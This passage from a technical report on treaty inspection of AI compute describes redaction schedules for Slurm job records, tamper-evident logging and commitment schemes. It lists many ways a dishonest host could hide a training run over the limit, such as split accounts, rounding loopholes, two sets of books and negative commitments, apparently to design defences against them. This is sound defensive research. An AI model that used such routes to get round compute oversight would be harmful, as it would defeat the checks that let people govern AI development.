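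*Quantifying the Re-identification Risk of Event Logs for Process Mining* (2020) measured how many cases in real logs, including a log of sepsis patients, had a unique sequence of steps. Making the data coarser clearly reduced the risk of re-identification. The study's estimates may be too low, because a skilled attacker would choose which details to match.

### Why inspectors need different redactions

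Google dealt with its most difficult concerns by limiting which machines the records covered. Its engineers chose a single cluster, which hid the size of the company's fleet. The cluster was old, had no unusual hardware, and was not dominated by any especially sensitive service, such as advertising. They also left out machines reserved for particular uses. A host with the same freedom could leave out the machines used for a forbidden run, so inspectors need every record from every machine in the cluster.

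Inspectors also need absolute numbers, because rescaling preserves only ratios. Deng (2021) explained in *CPU usage normalization and analysis* that the scaling factor in Google's trace cancels out when users divide a task's usage by its limit. If the host rescaled the example cluster to a size of 1.0, inspectors could still calculate that the 30-day job held 0.41 of it, but they would get the same figure whether the cluster had 200 accelerators or 200,000. At 40 per cent utilisation, a job with that share would perform about 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP on the smaller cluster, far below the limit of 10^25, and more than eight times the limit on the larger one.

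Differential privacy suits inspections even less than it suited Google, because it is designed to hide whether any single record is present, and a forbidden run may be a single record.

Google's readers could also assume that the company was honest. Before the release, its engineers compared the trace with a second internal source and found bugs in their own redaction code. An inspected host might introduce such errors on purpose, so each redaction has to protect the host's secrets without letting a dishonest host hide much computing behind it.

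### A redaction schedule

The schedule below applies both tests to the Slurm fields in the example record. "Coarsen" means to give a less precise value, and "pseudonymise" means to replace a value with a stand-in label.

| Field | Choice | Use to inspectors | Risk to the host or customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| JobID | Pseudonymise, by subtracting a secret number | Groups the entries left by restarts; gaps may point to missing jobs | Shows how many jobs customers submit |
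| User | Withhold | Little, once the customer has a label | Names staff and shows when they work |
| Account | Pseudonymise, with one label per customer | Shows whether a customer split a run | Shows the customer's total use |
| JobName, Comment | Withhold; add a declared type of work | The declared type is a claim to test | Names models and versions |
| Submit | Withhold | Shows waiting times, which chip-hours don't depend on | Shows working hours and urgency |
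| Start, End | Coarsen to the minute | Allow comparison with power readings | Date a training run |
| Elapsed | Keep | Needed to calculate chip-hours | Shows how long training took |
| NodeList | Pseudonymise | Shows whether two jobs claim the same node at once | May reveal the network's layout |
| AllocTRES | Keep nodes, accelerators and any chip model; withhold the rest | Needed for chip-hours and peak speed | Reveals the size of a run |
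| State | Keep | Suggests whether work continued in another job | Shows how often jobs fail |
| ExitCode | Withhold | Adds little to State | Gives clues to software faults |
| Restarts | Keep | Shows how many entries to expect | Shows how reliable the hardware is |
| SubmitLine, WorkDir, batch script | Withhold | Could support or contradict the declared type | Reveal the customer, data and model settings |
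| Usage readings from job steps, if recorded | Coarsen to one average per job | Show whether the chips were busy | Show how efficient the developer's software is |

Inspectors lose less information than they might expect when the host withholds the text fields. Even with unredacted Slurm records, *OmniPilot* could identify only 903 of 500,000 jobs as resembling vLLM, a common program for running language models, because the database doesn't record which model a job used. The project did not read job scripts because they were too sensitive. In place of the text fields, inspectors would get a declared job type, such as training or inference (running a finished model), much as the Shanghai and Alibaba files classify their jobs. The host would keep the original text unaltered in case of a dispute.

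Slurm numbers jobs roughly in the order it receives them, so a deleted record may leave a gap in the numbering. Replacing job numbers with random labels would hide such gaps. Subtracting the same secret number from every JobID preserves them, and it stops readers from directly matching a record to a job number that an engineer has posted in a public error report. This protection is weak, because anyone who matches one record some other way could work out the secret number.

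Each node needs the same label in every file that inspectors receive, including the repair history and the list of machines outside Slurm. Argonne National Laboratory similarly used the same key for host names in two tables in a set of cloud traces so that researchers could connect them. Cochard and Simon's labels also show each machine's type, which would help inspectors if a cluster contained several kinds of accelerator.

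Averaging the usage readings can help hide the type of neural network a job used, as well as the job's efficiency. Samsi and colleagues released GPU readings taken every 100 milliseconds and labelled some of the jobs by network type. Someone could try to train a program on data like these to recognise the type of network from a job's readings.

The example job's record would change as follows:

| Field | Original record | Redacted record |
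|---|---|---|
| JobID | 481207 | 13094 |
| User | kosei | Withheld |
| Account | northlake-pretraining | C-58 |
| JobName | heron4-pretrain | Withheld |
| Comment | project-id:heron-v4.0-pretrain | Withheld |
| Declared type | None | Training |
| Submit | 2026-07-06T09:14:22 | Withheld |
| Start | 2026-07-07T00:00:00 | 2026-07-07 00:00 |
| End | 2026-08-06T00:00:00 | 2026-08-06 00:00 |
| Elapsed | 30-00:00:00 | 30-00:00:00 |
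| NodeList | gpu[0001-1024] | 1,024 labels, such as n1733 |
| AllocTRES | node=1024, gres/gpu=8192, plus processors and memory | 1,024 nodes, 8,192 accelerators |
| State | COMPLETED | COMPLETED |
| ExitCode | 0:0 | Withheld |
| Restarts | 0 | 0 |
| SubmitLine, WorkDir, batch script | Command, directory and text of train_heron4.sh | Withheld |

Inspectors can still calculate that the job used 5.9 million chip-hours. They can see that customer C-58 declared the job as training, but the record names neither Northlake nor Heron 4.

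A host might also ask to merge small jobs into a single entry. The University of Chicago's *Open Data* page does this for a research cluster. It names a research group only if an operator has approved it and its figures clear an anonymity threshold, and it combines the rest under "Other". In an inspection, a host could cut a large run into small jobs and hide them in an "Other" entry. To limit this, the agreement could cap all merged jobs together at 1 per cent of the cluster's capacity. In the example, that is 432,000 chip-hours, about 6 per cent of what a run at the limit needs.

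### How long a pseudonym should last

Suppose Northlake wanted to train a model that needed 6.9 million chip-hours, enough to reach the limit. It could run three jobs one after another, each on 3,200 accelerators for 30 days, and submit them from three different accounts. If each job had its own label, inspectors would see what looked like three customers, each using a third of the limit. Labels that changed every month would have the same effect. With a single label that covered all of Northlake's accounts for the whole 90 days, inspectors would see the full 6.9 million.

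The same label would also let inspectors add up Northlake's other work on the cluster, including work unrelated to the agreement. If the label never changed, they could follow the company's growth from quarter to quarter. But changing every label at the end of each period would let a customer start a run in August, finish it in November and appear as two smaller customers.

One compromise is to give customers new labels each period unless they used more than a tenth of the limit, or 690,000 chip-hours, in the previous period. No customer could then complete more than a tenth of a forbidden run in one period and continue it under a new label in the next. A customer that stayed below the threshold every quarter could still finish the run, but it would need more than two years. Customers that kept their labels would lose some privacy, though labels protect these customers least.

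The host also has to decide how to make the labels. Reiss and colleagues list three methods: numbering the names in an order that carries no information, hashing them with a secret key, or encrypting them so that the key holder can reverse it. Numbering gives the shortest labels, but the only evidence of which customer has which number is a table that the host controls. With a keyed hash, the host can recalculate a label in front of inspectors to show that it came from a particular entry in the customer register.

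The calculation should start from that register entry, not the account name. "Northlake" and "northlake" produce unrelated hashes, so the spelling problems that Maheshwari and colleagues found at Oak Ridge would give one customer several labels. Even careful labelling would not stop a dishonest host from registering customers that don't exist.

Developers can also divide work between data centres. A single key for all of a host's sites would let inspectors add up a customer's jobs across them, but it would reveal the customer's total computing budget in that country. Separate keys protect the total better, though an intersection attack might still match the largest customers' labels across sites. For a rule about single training runs, separate keys seem the better default if inspectors can ask whether two suspicious labels belong to the same customer. The agreement would have to limit such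 questions, because inspectors could combine the answers to link a customer's jobs across sites.

### How far to round times

Rounding start and end times to the nearest hour would change the recorded duration of a 30-day job on 8,192 chips by at most an hour, which is 8,192 chip-hours or 0.14 per cent of the job's total. But clusters run many short jobs. Li and colleagues give a median job length of five hours in Alibaba's trace and two minutes in Shanghai AI Lab's. With hourly rounding, most two-minute jobs would appear to take no time.

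A dishonest host could also exploit the rounding. If a job ran from 00:29 to 04:31, the record would show it running from 00:00 to 05:00. The next job on the same node could start at 05:29 and be recorded as starting at 05:00, so the records would show no gap. The host would have 58 minutes of unrecorded time in every five hours. If it did the same on every node, it would have 19 per cent of the cluster's capacity, which is more than the 16 per cent that a run at the limit needs. The host would have to stop and restart the hidden run every few hours, which would be awkward, but developers routinely save a model and resume training later.

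Keeping the exact duration closes this loophole, because the first job's entry would then show 4 hours and 2 minutes. Inspectors could add up the durations on each node and find the missing time, however the start and end times are rounded.

Coarser start times would still make it harder to match jobs with changes in the building's power use, and they would do little to protect the host. Outages and holidays last for hours or days, so hourly rounding would not disguise them. Cochard and Simon's records show fewer submissions during traditional holidays, and their paper lists the four days in 2024 when the centre closed for maintenance. Hiding dates from someone who knows when such holidays and closures fell would require rounding to a week or more. Rounding to the minute only removes the seconds that could match a record to a line in a leaked log file.

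### Customers too large to hide

Some customers are recognisable by their size. In Cochard and Simon's data, one account submitted 35.7 per cent of all jobs, and one of its users submitted most of those. Anyone who knew which research group used the French centre most heavily could probably name the account. Northlake held 41 per cent of the example cluster for a month, which few companies could afford. If only one of them was known to rent from this host, the label C-58 would not hide Northlake's identity.

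The usual ways of hiding small groups don't work for Northlake. Chicago's "Other" category hides a small group within a larger one, but no other group is large enough to hide Northlake. Giving the company several labels would disguise its size, but it would also prevent inspectors from adding up its jobs. An agreement on the largest training runs mostly concerns customers of this size, so the host should assume that inspectors will guess who they are.

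On a cluster that an AI developer owns and uses alone, the customer's identity is not secret. The labels would then stand for teams or projects, and inspectors would have to treat them all as one owner when adding up jobs.

Restricting who sees the file would protect large customers more than any pseudonym would. Reiss and colleagues mention an archive of internet traffic whose users must promise not to defeat the privacy protections, but such promises are hard to enforce once a file is public. They are easier to enforce on an inspection team, which is small and whose members are known by name to both sides. The agreement can require the team to read the records on the host's premises and can set penalties for passing anything on. The pseudonym is still useful under these rules, because a leaked page would contain no official confirmation that C-58 was Northlake.

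### What size and dates reveal about a developer

A rival who saw the redacted example record could estimate Northlake's training budget in a few minutes. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the job cost about $11.8 million. At 40 per cent utilisation, it performed about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which gives a rough idea of the class of model Northlake was building.

Rounding doesn't solve this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, concealed names and rounded figures for the Chinese systems in its database, according to its *GPU Clusters Documentation*. That makes sense for a public list of clusters, but in a job record, 8,000 accelerators instead of 8,192 would change the estimated cost by only 2 per cent. A range wide enough to obscure the budget, such as 4 to 8 million chip-hours, would include the 6.9 million needed to reach the limit, so inspectors couldn't tell whether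 the job had reached it.

The dates reveal more when a label links several jobs. If C-58 ran a series of smaller training jobs after the large one ended on 6 August, Northlake was probably refining the model. A sharp rise in its inference work in September might then mean that a release was close.

Delay offers some protection, because inspectors who received the file after the period closed on 28 September would learn about the August job more than seven weeks after it ended. Google's engineers doubted that waiting would work for a public trace, because some products stay secret for years and the data would be out of date by the time it was safe to release. Inspectors face the same problem on a shorter timescale, since each week of delay gives a host that has broken the agreement another week to use the model.

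Alibaba was willing to publish some information of this kind. Li and colleagues state that the largest generative AI job in the trace used more than 2,000 GPUs at once and over 800,000 GPU-hours. But the trace leaves out the jobs that inspectors would most need to see, which are the initial training runs of Alibaba's largest models. These usually run on separate clusters with the most advanced chips.

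## Making later changes to the records detectable

Redaction makes records easier to falsify, because inspectors can't compare the redacted entries with the originals. By the time the host prepares the file, it also knows what happened during the period and what it needs to explain. To stop the host from revising the records with hindsight, the agreement can require it to send inspectors a cryptographic commitment for each batch of records soon after the scheduler creates them. A commitment is a short value calculated from the records. It doesn't reveal them, but it no longer matches them if anyone changes them afterwards.

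Engineers already use commitments on a large scale to protect other kinds of log. In an inspection, they would have to expose five kinds of falsification:

- **Editing.** The host changes a real record, for example by cutting the example job's 8,192 accelerators to 512.
- **Deleting.** The host removes a record and lists the accelerators as idle.
- **Inserting.** The host adds jobs that never ran, to explain time that a forbidden run used.
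- **Backdating.** The host creates a record in September and gives it a July date.
- **Keeping two sets of books.** The host maintains two versions of the records and shows them to different inspectors.

### Hash chains

A hash function reduces data of any length to a short value, called a hash. It could be used with a key to generate customer labels, but it also works without one. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 32 bytes. Changing a single digit of the data gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

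A hash chain uses this property to protect a whole file. The host hashes the first record, hashes the result together with the second record, and continues this way to the end. The final hash depends on every record and on their order. Inspectors who hold only that hash can detect a change anywhere in the file, but they have to recompute the whole chain to do so.

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) uses such a chain to protect logs on machines that an attacker might take over, such as electronic wallets. The machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted computer elsewhere. After each entry, it uses the key to calculate a check value for the chain, replaces the key with a hash of itself and deletes the old one. An attacker who breaks in at noon finds only the noon key and can't work out the earlier ones, so they can't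 forge the morning's entries. They can still delete entries, but the trusted computer will detect this the next time the two machines communicate.

Their log also encrypted each type of entry with its own keys, so a reader could check the whole chain while decrypting only the types they were permitted to see.

But the design protects only entries that the machine wrote before the break-in. A dishonest host controls its scheduler from the first day and could keep a copy of every old key, so inspectors need a method that works even if the host was never honest.

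### Merkle trees and tree heads

Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) proposes a method for making later changes to a log detectable. It assumes that the logger is never trusted and that at least one honest auditor checks its work. After each new entry, the logger issues a signed commitment to the log's contents. On request, it must prove that a particular entry is in the log and that the current log still contains everything an earlier commitment covered.

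A hash chain could support both proofs, but they would be very long. In a log of 80 million events, proving that it contained one randomly chosen event would take an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 MB. Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed about 3 KB. It used a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. Transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, part of a site about open-source logging tools, illustrates the tree with four records. With simpler labels, it works like this:

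1. The host hashes each record separately, which gives A, B, C and D.
2. It hashes A and B together to get AB, and C and D together to get CD.
3. It hashes AB and CD together to get a single value, the tree head.

To prove that the third record is in the tree, the host supplies the record along with D and AB. Inspectors hash the record to get C, combine C with D to get CD, and combine CD with AB. If the result matches the head they already hold, the record was in the log when the host issued that head. The inspectors see only hashes of the other records.

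Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For 2^20 records, or about a million, a proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, a total of 640 bytes.

A similar proof shows that the host has only added to the log. If the log grows from four records to seven, the new head is the hash of the old head joined to a single value that covers the three new records. The host supplies that value, and inspectors hash it with the old head to check that the result matches the new head. If the host had altered any of the first four records, it could not supply a value that passes this check. Logs of other sizes need a few more hashes, up to 21 for a log of 2^20 records.

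The host also digitally signs each head. Anyone can check the signature, but only the host can produce it, so the host can't later deny having issued the head.

Certificate Transparency applies the same idea to the web. Browsers rely on certificates to confirm that they have reached the right site, and attackers have an obvious use for a false one. Public logs list certificates as authorities issue them, so a site's owner can spot any that it didn't request. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, the 2021 specification for version 2.0, note that its tree is essentially Crosby and Wallach's. Developers have since extended the approach to software updates and the distribution of encryption keys, according to Lavagnino (2026), in *What Makes a Log Transparent?*

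An agreement that lasted for years would also need to allow for changes in log format. Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates and runs logs, announced that in February 2026 it would close its logs built to the original 2013 design and use only a newer design (Aas, 2025). If a host changed formats, it could put the old log's final head in the first entry of the new log to keep the history unbroken.

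### A protocol for the example cluster

No published system appears to make later changes to job records detectable for treaty inspectors. The nearest design for jobs is in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026), which proposes a market where strangers rent out their GPUs. The market's operator signs a description of each job before sending the job to a machine. When the job ends, the operator and the machine's owner both sign a receipt, which goes into an append-only log. Every accepted job must end in either a receipt or a record that someone aborted it, so a job can't disappear unnoticed halfway through.

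The example cluster could use a similar pair of records:

1. When Slurm grants an allocation, a program on the controller creates a start record with the customer, nodes, accelerators, start time and declared type of work. When the allocation ends, the program creates an end record with the end time, duration and final state.
2. Every ten minutes, the host adds exactly 64 records to a Merkle tree. If fewer than 64 are waiting, it makes up the number with empty ones.
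3. The host signs the new tree head and sends it to the inspectors with a proof that the tree has only grown.
4. The inspectors check the proof, note when the head arrived and store it.
5. After the period closes, the host supplies a redacted version of every record, including the empty ones. The inspectors rebuild the tree and compare the result with the last head.

Over 90 days, the inspectors would receive 12,960 heads, totalling about 1.2 MB with their signatures. The finished tree would have 829,440 entries, and the proof for any one of them would fit in 640 bytes. Inspectors wouldn't need these proofs when rebuilding the whole tree, but they would need one if the host later had to produce a single record in a dispute.

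The 30-day job's start record would enter the tree in the first batch of 7 July, and its end record would follow on 6 August. If the host later lowered the recorded number of accelerators or deleted the job's records, the rebuilt tree would have a different head. A false job added in September with a July date would be detectable because its date would not match its batch. The host would have about ten minutes after each event to decide what to record.

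Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, divides the data in the same way. The inspectors hold only hashes, while the host keeps the original data on its own premises. Inspectors can later pick hashes at random and demand the data behind them. The host fails the check if it can't produce the data or if the data don't match the hash. The design covers network traffic, which is far larger in volume and far more sensitive than job records.

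Slurm records sometimes need honest corrections, such as repairs to runaway jobs. Under this protocol, an administrator would add a correction that refers to the earlier record and gives a reason. Inspectors would see both versions and could ask about a job whose duration had fallen from 30 days to zero. Records that reached the tree late because of an outage would also need an explanation.

### How timing and batch size could reveal jobs

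Under the protocol, the host sends a new head every ten minutes, regardless of how many jobs the cluster has started. If it sent one whenever a job started, inspectors would learn the timing of every job as it happened. That would undo the protection the host gets from handing over the redacted file only after the period has closed.

Tree heads in Certificate Transparency include the size of the tree, so a sudden increase in the number of records would also show that many jobs had started. Adding a batch of 64 records each time keeps the growth constant. The host should also shuffle the records within each batch, because their order could show which job started first.

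A dishonest host might claim that a record of a real job was only padding. To prevent this, each empty record must be a commitment to the word "empty", which the host must reveal at the end of the period. The host can't show that a real job's record is a commitment to "empty". If the host could leave some of the 829,440 entries unexplained, it could delete jobs without changing the tree.

The batch size has to suit the cluster. Sixty-four records every ten minutes is enough for about 4,600 jobs a day, since each job needs two records. If 200 of a customer's short jobs started at once, the last start records would wait an extra half hour. The agreement could require the host to add records of the largest jobs first, so that a burst of small jobs couldn't delay the record of a large training run.

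Shorter intervals would leave the host less time to invent a record. Newer Certificate Transparency logs usually add certificates within a minute, according to *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, a message to the project's policy group. A ten-minute interval seems adequate for training runs that last weeks, and it gives Slurm time to recover from brief faults.

### Catching two sets of books

A valid proof shows that a record belongs to a particular tree, but a host could maintain two trees, one showing Northlake with 8,192 accelerators and another showing sixteen invented customers with 512 each. Both trees grow correctly, and every proof from either one is valid. *Split-View Attack Protection for Transparency Systems*, from Austria's Secure Information Technology Center (A-SIT), calls this a split-view attack. Laurie and colleagues warn that the checks in their specification can't detect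 it, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

To guard against this, at least two recipients should compare heads. If two states inspect the same cluster, the heads they received for the same ten minutes should be identical. Inspectors from a single state also need to compare heads, because the host could send one tree's heads to their headquarters and show the other tree to the team on site. The team should get its heads from headquarters and never from the host.

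A head is short enough to read over the telephone, and the inspectors should compare all 32 bytes of it. Schneier and Kelsey suggested something similar for their log and thought 20 decimal digits of the hash would usually be enough. That is too few here, because a host that writes both trees can keep adjusting them until their shortened heads match. With 20 digits, this would take roughly ten billion attempts, which is easy for a modern computer.

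On the web, independent parties called witnesses make the comparison. A witness signs a new head only after checking that it is consistent with the heads it signed before. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a network of 15 small devices, built from open-source hardware and held by trusted custodians. A neutral state could run a witness for an AI agreement without seeing any job records, because it would need only the heads and the proofs. The fixed intervals and padding would keep it from learning how busy the cluster was.

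Certificate Transparency separates the authorities that issue certificates from the operators that run the logs, whereas a host would both produce the records and run the log. Valsorda, who develops open-source cryptography, describes a newer family of logs that also combine the two roles and have stronger protection against split views.

The two sides could go further by linking their logs. Schneier and Kelsey proposed that machines record one another's latest hashes, so that an altered log would conflict with the others. If clusters in the US and China exchanged these hashes every ten minutes, neither country could alter its earlier records undetected without the other's help. Linking only the host's own sites would achieve much less, because the same state could order all of them to change their records.

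### How to verify a record with missing fields

Redaction creates a difficulty for the tree. If the host hashed the whole of the example record and later removed the account name, inspectors would calculate a different hash and could not tell redaction from fraud. The host can avoid this by committing to each field separately:

1. It generates a random number, called a salt, for each field.
2. It hashes the salt together with the field's name and value. The result is the field's commitment.
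3. It lists the commitments in a fixed order and hashes the list. This hash represents the record in the Merkle tree.
4. When it hands over the redacted record, it supplies all the field commitments, but it gives the salts and values only for the fields that inspectors may see.
5. Inspectors recalculate the commitments for the open fields, combine them with those for the closed fields and check the result against the tree.

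Some values that inspectors see are replacements for the originals, such as the label C-58. The host has to commit to both the replacement and the original when it creates the record. For the 30-day job, the main commitments would be as follows.

| Field | Record | Committed value | Does the host open it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| JobID | Start and end | 481207 | No |
| Job label | Start and end | 13094 | Yes |
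| Account | Start | northlake-pretraining | No |
| Customer label | Start | C-58 | Yes |
| JobName | Start | heron4-pretrain | No |
| Declared type | Start | Training | Yes |
| Start, to the minute | Start | 2026-07-07 00:00 | Yes |
| Node labels | Start | 1,024 labels | Yes |
| Accelerators | Start | 8,192 | Yes |
| Batch script | Start | Full text of train_heron4.sh | No |
| End, to the minute | End | 2026-08-06 00:00 | Yes |
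| Elapsed | End | 30-00:00:00 | Yes |
| State | End | COMPLETED | Yes |

If the host changed 8,192 to 512 when it opened the accelerator field, the commitment would no longer match. The closed fields are equally hard to change. If inspectors later disputed the declared type and the host agreed to show a neutral expert the script, the expert could confirm that it was the text the host committed to in July.

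The commitments don't show that each replacement matches its original. The host could have labelled one of Northlake's accounts C-58 and another C-71. To limit this, before the period begins, the host should commit to the secret key for customer labels and to the number it subtracts from each JobID. Any label it recalculates in front of inspectors would then have to use the original key.

Without salts, the closed fields would be easy to guess. A rival that obtained the unsalted hash of "northlake-pretraining" could take 2,000 company names, add 50 common endings such as "-pretraining" and "-research", and hash all 100,000 combinations. A laptop that calculates a million hashes a second would find the match within a tenth of a second. With a random 128-bit salt, the rival would have to try about 3.4 × 10^38 salts for each combination.

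Each field in each record needs its own salt. If all the fields in a record shared a salt, opening the accelerator field would reveal that salt, and inspectors could then test guesses at the account name against its commitment. If every Northlake record used the same salt for the account field, inspectors could link the company's jobs by their matching commitments, even after its label changed.

### Redactable signatures and disclosure standards

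Designers of digital identity documents face a similar problem. Someone proving their age with a digital licence shouldn't have to show their address. In November 2025, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published a standard for this, SD-JWT, as *RFC 9901* by Fett, Yasuda and Campbell. An issuer signs a document that contains salted hashes in place of the values, and the holder chooses which values to reveal, along with their salts. The standard recommends 128-bit salts. Mobile driving licences work on the same principle, as does SD-CWT, a more compact format that an IETF group is drafting.

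A host could reuse much of SD-JWT's software but would have to change some of the rules, because the standard assumes that the issuer and the holder are separate. For example, a government issues a licence and a citizen shows it, so the citizen can't alter what the government signed. In an inspection, the host is both the issuer and the holder of the records.

SD-JWT hides the names of closed fields as well as their values. A dishonest host could exploit this by committing to two accelerator counts for the same job, such as 8,192 and 512, and opening whichever suited it. Job records therefore need a fixed template with exactly one commitment for each named field. If a field such as the comment is blank, the host commits to a blank value. The standard also lets an issuer add decoy hashes to disguise the number of fields, but a fixed template makes them unnecessary.

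The main alternatives are redactable signatures and a related method called BBS signatures.

| Method | How it works | Effect on an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Salted hashes | The issuer signs a list of field hashes, and the holder opens some of them | Simple, and closed fields remain visible as gaps |
| Redactable signatures | The holder cuts parts out of a signed document, and a valid signature remains for the rest | Some versions also hide the fact that anything is missing, which inspectors couldn't accept |
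| BBS signatures | The holder creates a new proof for the chosen fields each time it shows the document | Two recipients can't tell whether they have seen the same document |

Salted hashes suit job records better than BBS signatures do, and they are simpler. Fett and colleagues explain that two organisations that receive the same SD-JWT, a credential that uses salted hashes, can tell by comparing their copies that it is the same one, whichever fields its holder revealed. BBS signatures prevent this, which protects the privacy of a citizen who shows a licence in several places. Inspectors from different states, however, need to be able to confirm that they have received the same record.

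### Proving a total without showing the jobs

Inspectors sometimes need a total more than the individual figures. For example, if the agreement lets the host merge small jobs under "Other", inspectors need to know that the merged jobs together stay within the cap of 432,000 chip-hours. Pedersen commitments let them add up the values behind the commitments, which ordinary hashes don't allow.

To commit to a job's chip-hours, x, the host picks a random number, r, and calculates

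C = g^x × h^r

Here g and h are public values in a system of arithmetic where multiplying is easy but recovering an exponent is not practical. The random r hides x. Multiplying two commitments adds their exponents:

C₁ × C₂ = g^(x₁ + x₂) × h^(r₁ + r₂)

The product is therefore a commitment to the sum. Suppose three jobs used 1,200, 350 and 2,450 chip-hours. The host reveals the total of 4,000 and the sum of the three random numbers. Inspectors multiply the three commitments and check that the product matches these two figures. They learn the total but not the size of each job.

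Neither side should choose g and h freely. A host that knew the mathematical relationship between them could commit to one value and later open the commitment as any other. The usual solution is to derive both from a public hash, so that nobody knows the relationship.

A dishonest host could also cancel out a large job with a negative one. Suppose the genuine small jobs used 132,000 chip-hours and the host had also put a forbidden run of 6.9 million under "Other". It could add an imaginary job of minus 6.6 million to bring the total down to 432,000, and the commitments would look no different from any others.

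A range proof prevents this by showing that a hidden number lies between fixed limits. In one simple version, the host writes the number in binary and commits to each digit separately. It then proves that each digit is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the committed number, which is impossible if the number is negative. Limiting each merged job to 12 binary digits would also keep it below 4,096 chip-hours, so a large run couldn't appear as a single entry. The cryptocurrency Monero has used Pedersen commitments and range proofs for years to hide transaction amounts, with money at stake.

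Range proofs could also protect Northlake's training budget better than rounding can. The host would subtract the company's total from the limit of 6.9 million and prove that the result was not negative. Inspectors would learn that Northlake had stayed within the limit, but not by how much. But the host would also have to close the node list, the accelerator count and the duration, because anyone could calculate the job's size from those. Inspectors would lose much of what they need to compare with physical evidence, so this approach suits small jobs better than the largest ones.

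### Zero-knowledge proofs of other questions

A range proof is a simple kind of zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a host could use more general proofs to answer almost any question about its records. It could prove that no two jobs held the same node at the same time, or that labels C-58 and C-71 belonged to different customers, without revealing the nodes or the customers' names.

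The difficulty is the amount of computation required. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VCAUSE*, considered general-purpose proofs for searching large security logs but rejected them as too computationally demanding at that scale. Proofs about AI models are also impractical for routine use. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, considers them computationally prohibitive for language models with tens of billions of parameters.

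Job records are much smaller than either, but a proof covering all of them would still require a large calculation. Expressing one SHA-256 hash in a general proof takes roughly 25,000 elementary steps. With about 20 hashes for each of the 829,440 records, checking the hashes alone would take around 4 × 10^11 steps. A proof about the 500 largest jobs might need 20,000 hashes, or 5 × 10^8 steps, which is far more manageable. Hash functions designed for such proofs would reduce both step counts.

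If the host proves something about only 500 jobs, inspectors need to know that it hasn't left out a larger one. In what Song and colleagues call the completeness problem, someone who retrieves only part of a log can check each entry but can't tell whether other relevant entries exist. Their system solves this without general proofs by storing the lowest and highest search terms beneath each branch of a Merkle tree, so a search can also show that nothing else matches. The system protects the log's integrity but doesn't keep its contents secret. It processed 25 million log entries in two minutes and produced a proof for a large search in 49 milliseconds.

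A related method from Crosby and Wallach would suit job records. The host flags every job above an agreed size, such as 69,000 chip-hours, and marks each branch of the tree that contains a flagged job. It opens all the marked branches to inspectors and leaves the rest closed. The marks are part of the hashes, so the host can't remove one later without changing the hashes. Inspectors could open a random sample of unflagged jobs to check that they were below the agreed size.

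### Logging software on secure hardware

The methods described so far don't show which program created the records, so they can't expose a modified version of Slurm that omits certain jobs. Remote attestation is meant to identify the program. Some processors can run software in a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't access. As Bicakci describes it, the processor hashes the software as it loads, then signs the hash together with a fresh number sent by the checker. The checker confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the hash matches the approved software, and that the number is the one it sent.

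If the host ran an approved logging program in this way, it couldn't switch to a modified version without inspectors noticing. The program could also calculate the redacted values itself, which would give inspectors more reason to believe that C-58 was the correct label. But attestation covers only the software inside the protected area. If Slurm's controller ran outside that area, a modified controller could withhold jobs from the logging program. Even an approved controller has no record of work that someone starts outside Slurm.

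Rival states have good reason to distrust the hardware too. The signature depends on a key inside the chip, and the chip's manufacturer vouches for that key. Intel and AMD, which make the best-known chips of this kind for servers, are both American. Chinese inspectors at a US data centre might suspect that Washington had ordered the manufacturer to vouch for a false key. A Chinese host might fear that the same chip would leak the fields it was supposed to protect. US inspectors in China would worry instead about the host tampering with the chips, since it has them in its own building and can attack them for as long as it likes.

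Examining the chips wouldn't show whether they could be trusted. Cankaya cites research in which engineers sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. The change added no circuits and was nearly impossible to see under an electron microscope. Cankaya argues that rivals should each bring their own simple device and stop trying to build a chip that both can trust. Both devices would receive the same data, and nothing would leave the building unless their results agreed. Glass fibre splitters would copy the data, and both sides could inspect the splitters because they contain no electronics. For job records, this would let each side calculate the tree heads on hardware it trusted, though the host would still supply the records.

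### Records that were false from the start

No commitment can show that a record was true when the host created it. Kelsey warned, about his own work with Schneier, that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written" (message preserved in Travis H., 2006, *Interesting bit of a quote*). Merkle trees let inspectors check what a dishonest author does later, but they don't make the original entries more accurate. Witnesses don't help either, because they never look at the entries.

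*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system for recording the actions of AI agents that has the same weakness. The system combines signatures, trusted timestamps, a Merkle tree and signed statements of what has been redacted, and it rejected all three kinds of tampering in its tests. But anyone who holds the signing key, as the host does in an inspection, can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

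A host that planned to cheat could therefore leave a forbidden run out of the log from the beginning, or record it as the work of a hundred invented customers. The protocol makes the second plan harder, because the host has to invent the customers' jobs as the run proceeds. Suppose the run crashes on the ninth day and restarts two hours later on different nodes. A host that wrote its records after the run could give the hundred jobs a plausible variety of end times. Under the protocol, it has ten minutes to decide what to record. It can record all hundred jobs as ending at once, which would look odd for unrelated customers, or record them as still running while their accelerators sit idle, in which case the building's power readings for those two hours may contradict the log.

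## Working out job size, duration and computation from redacted records

Suppose the records are honest and the host has redacted them as agreed. Inspectors then have to work out whether any training run exceeded 10^25 FLOP. They can use the formula that Avellar and Grunewald give for their export audit:

FLOP = accelerators × seconds × peak rate × utilisation

The redacted record contains the number of accelerators and the duration, but not utilisation. If it also names the chip model, inspectors can look up the peak rate in the manufacturer's specifications. For the 30-day job on 8,192 accelerators, multiplying the number of accelerators by the duration in seconds and the peak rate gives 8,192 × 2,592,000 × 10^15, or 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The table shows how much the answer depends on utilisation.

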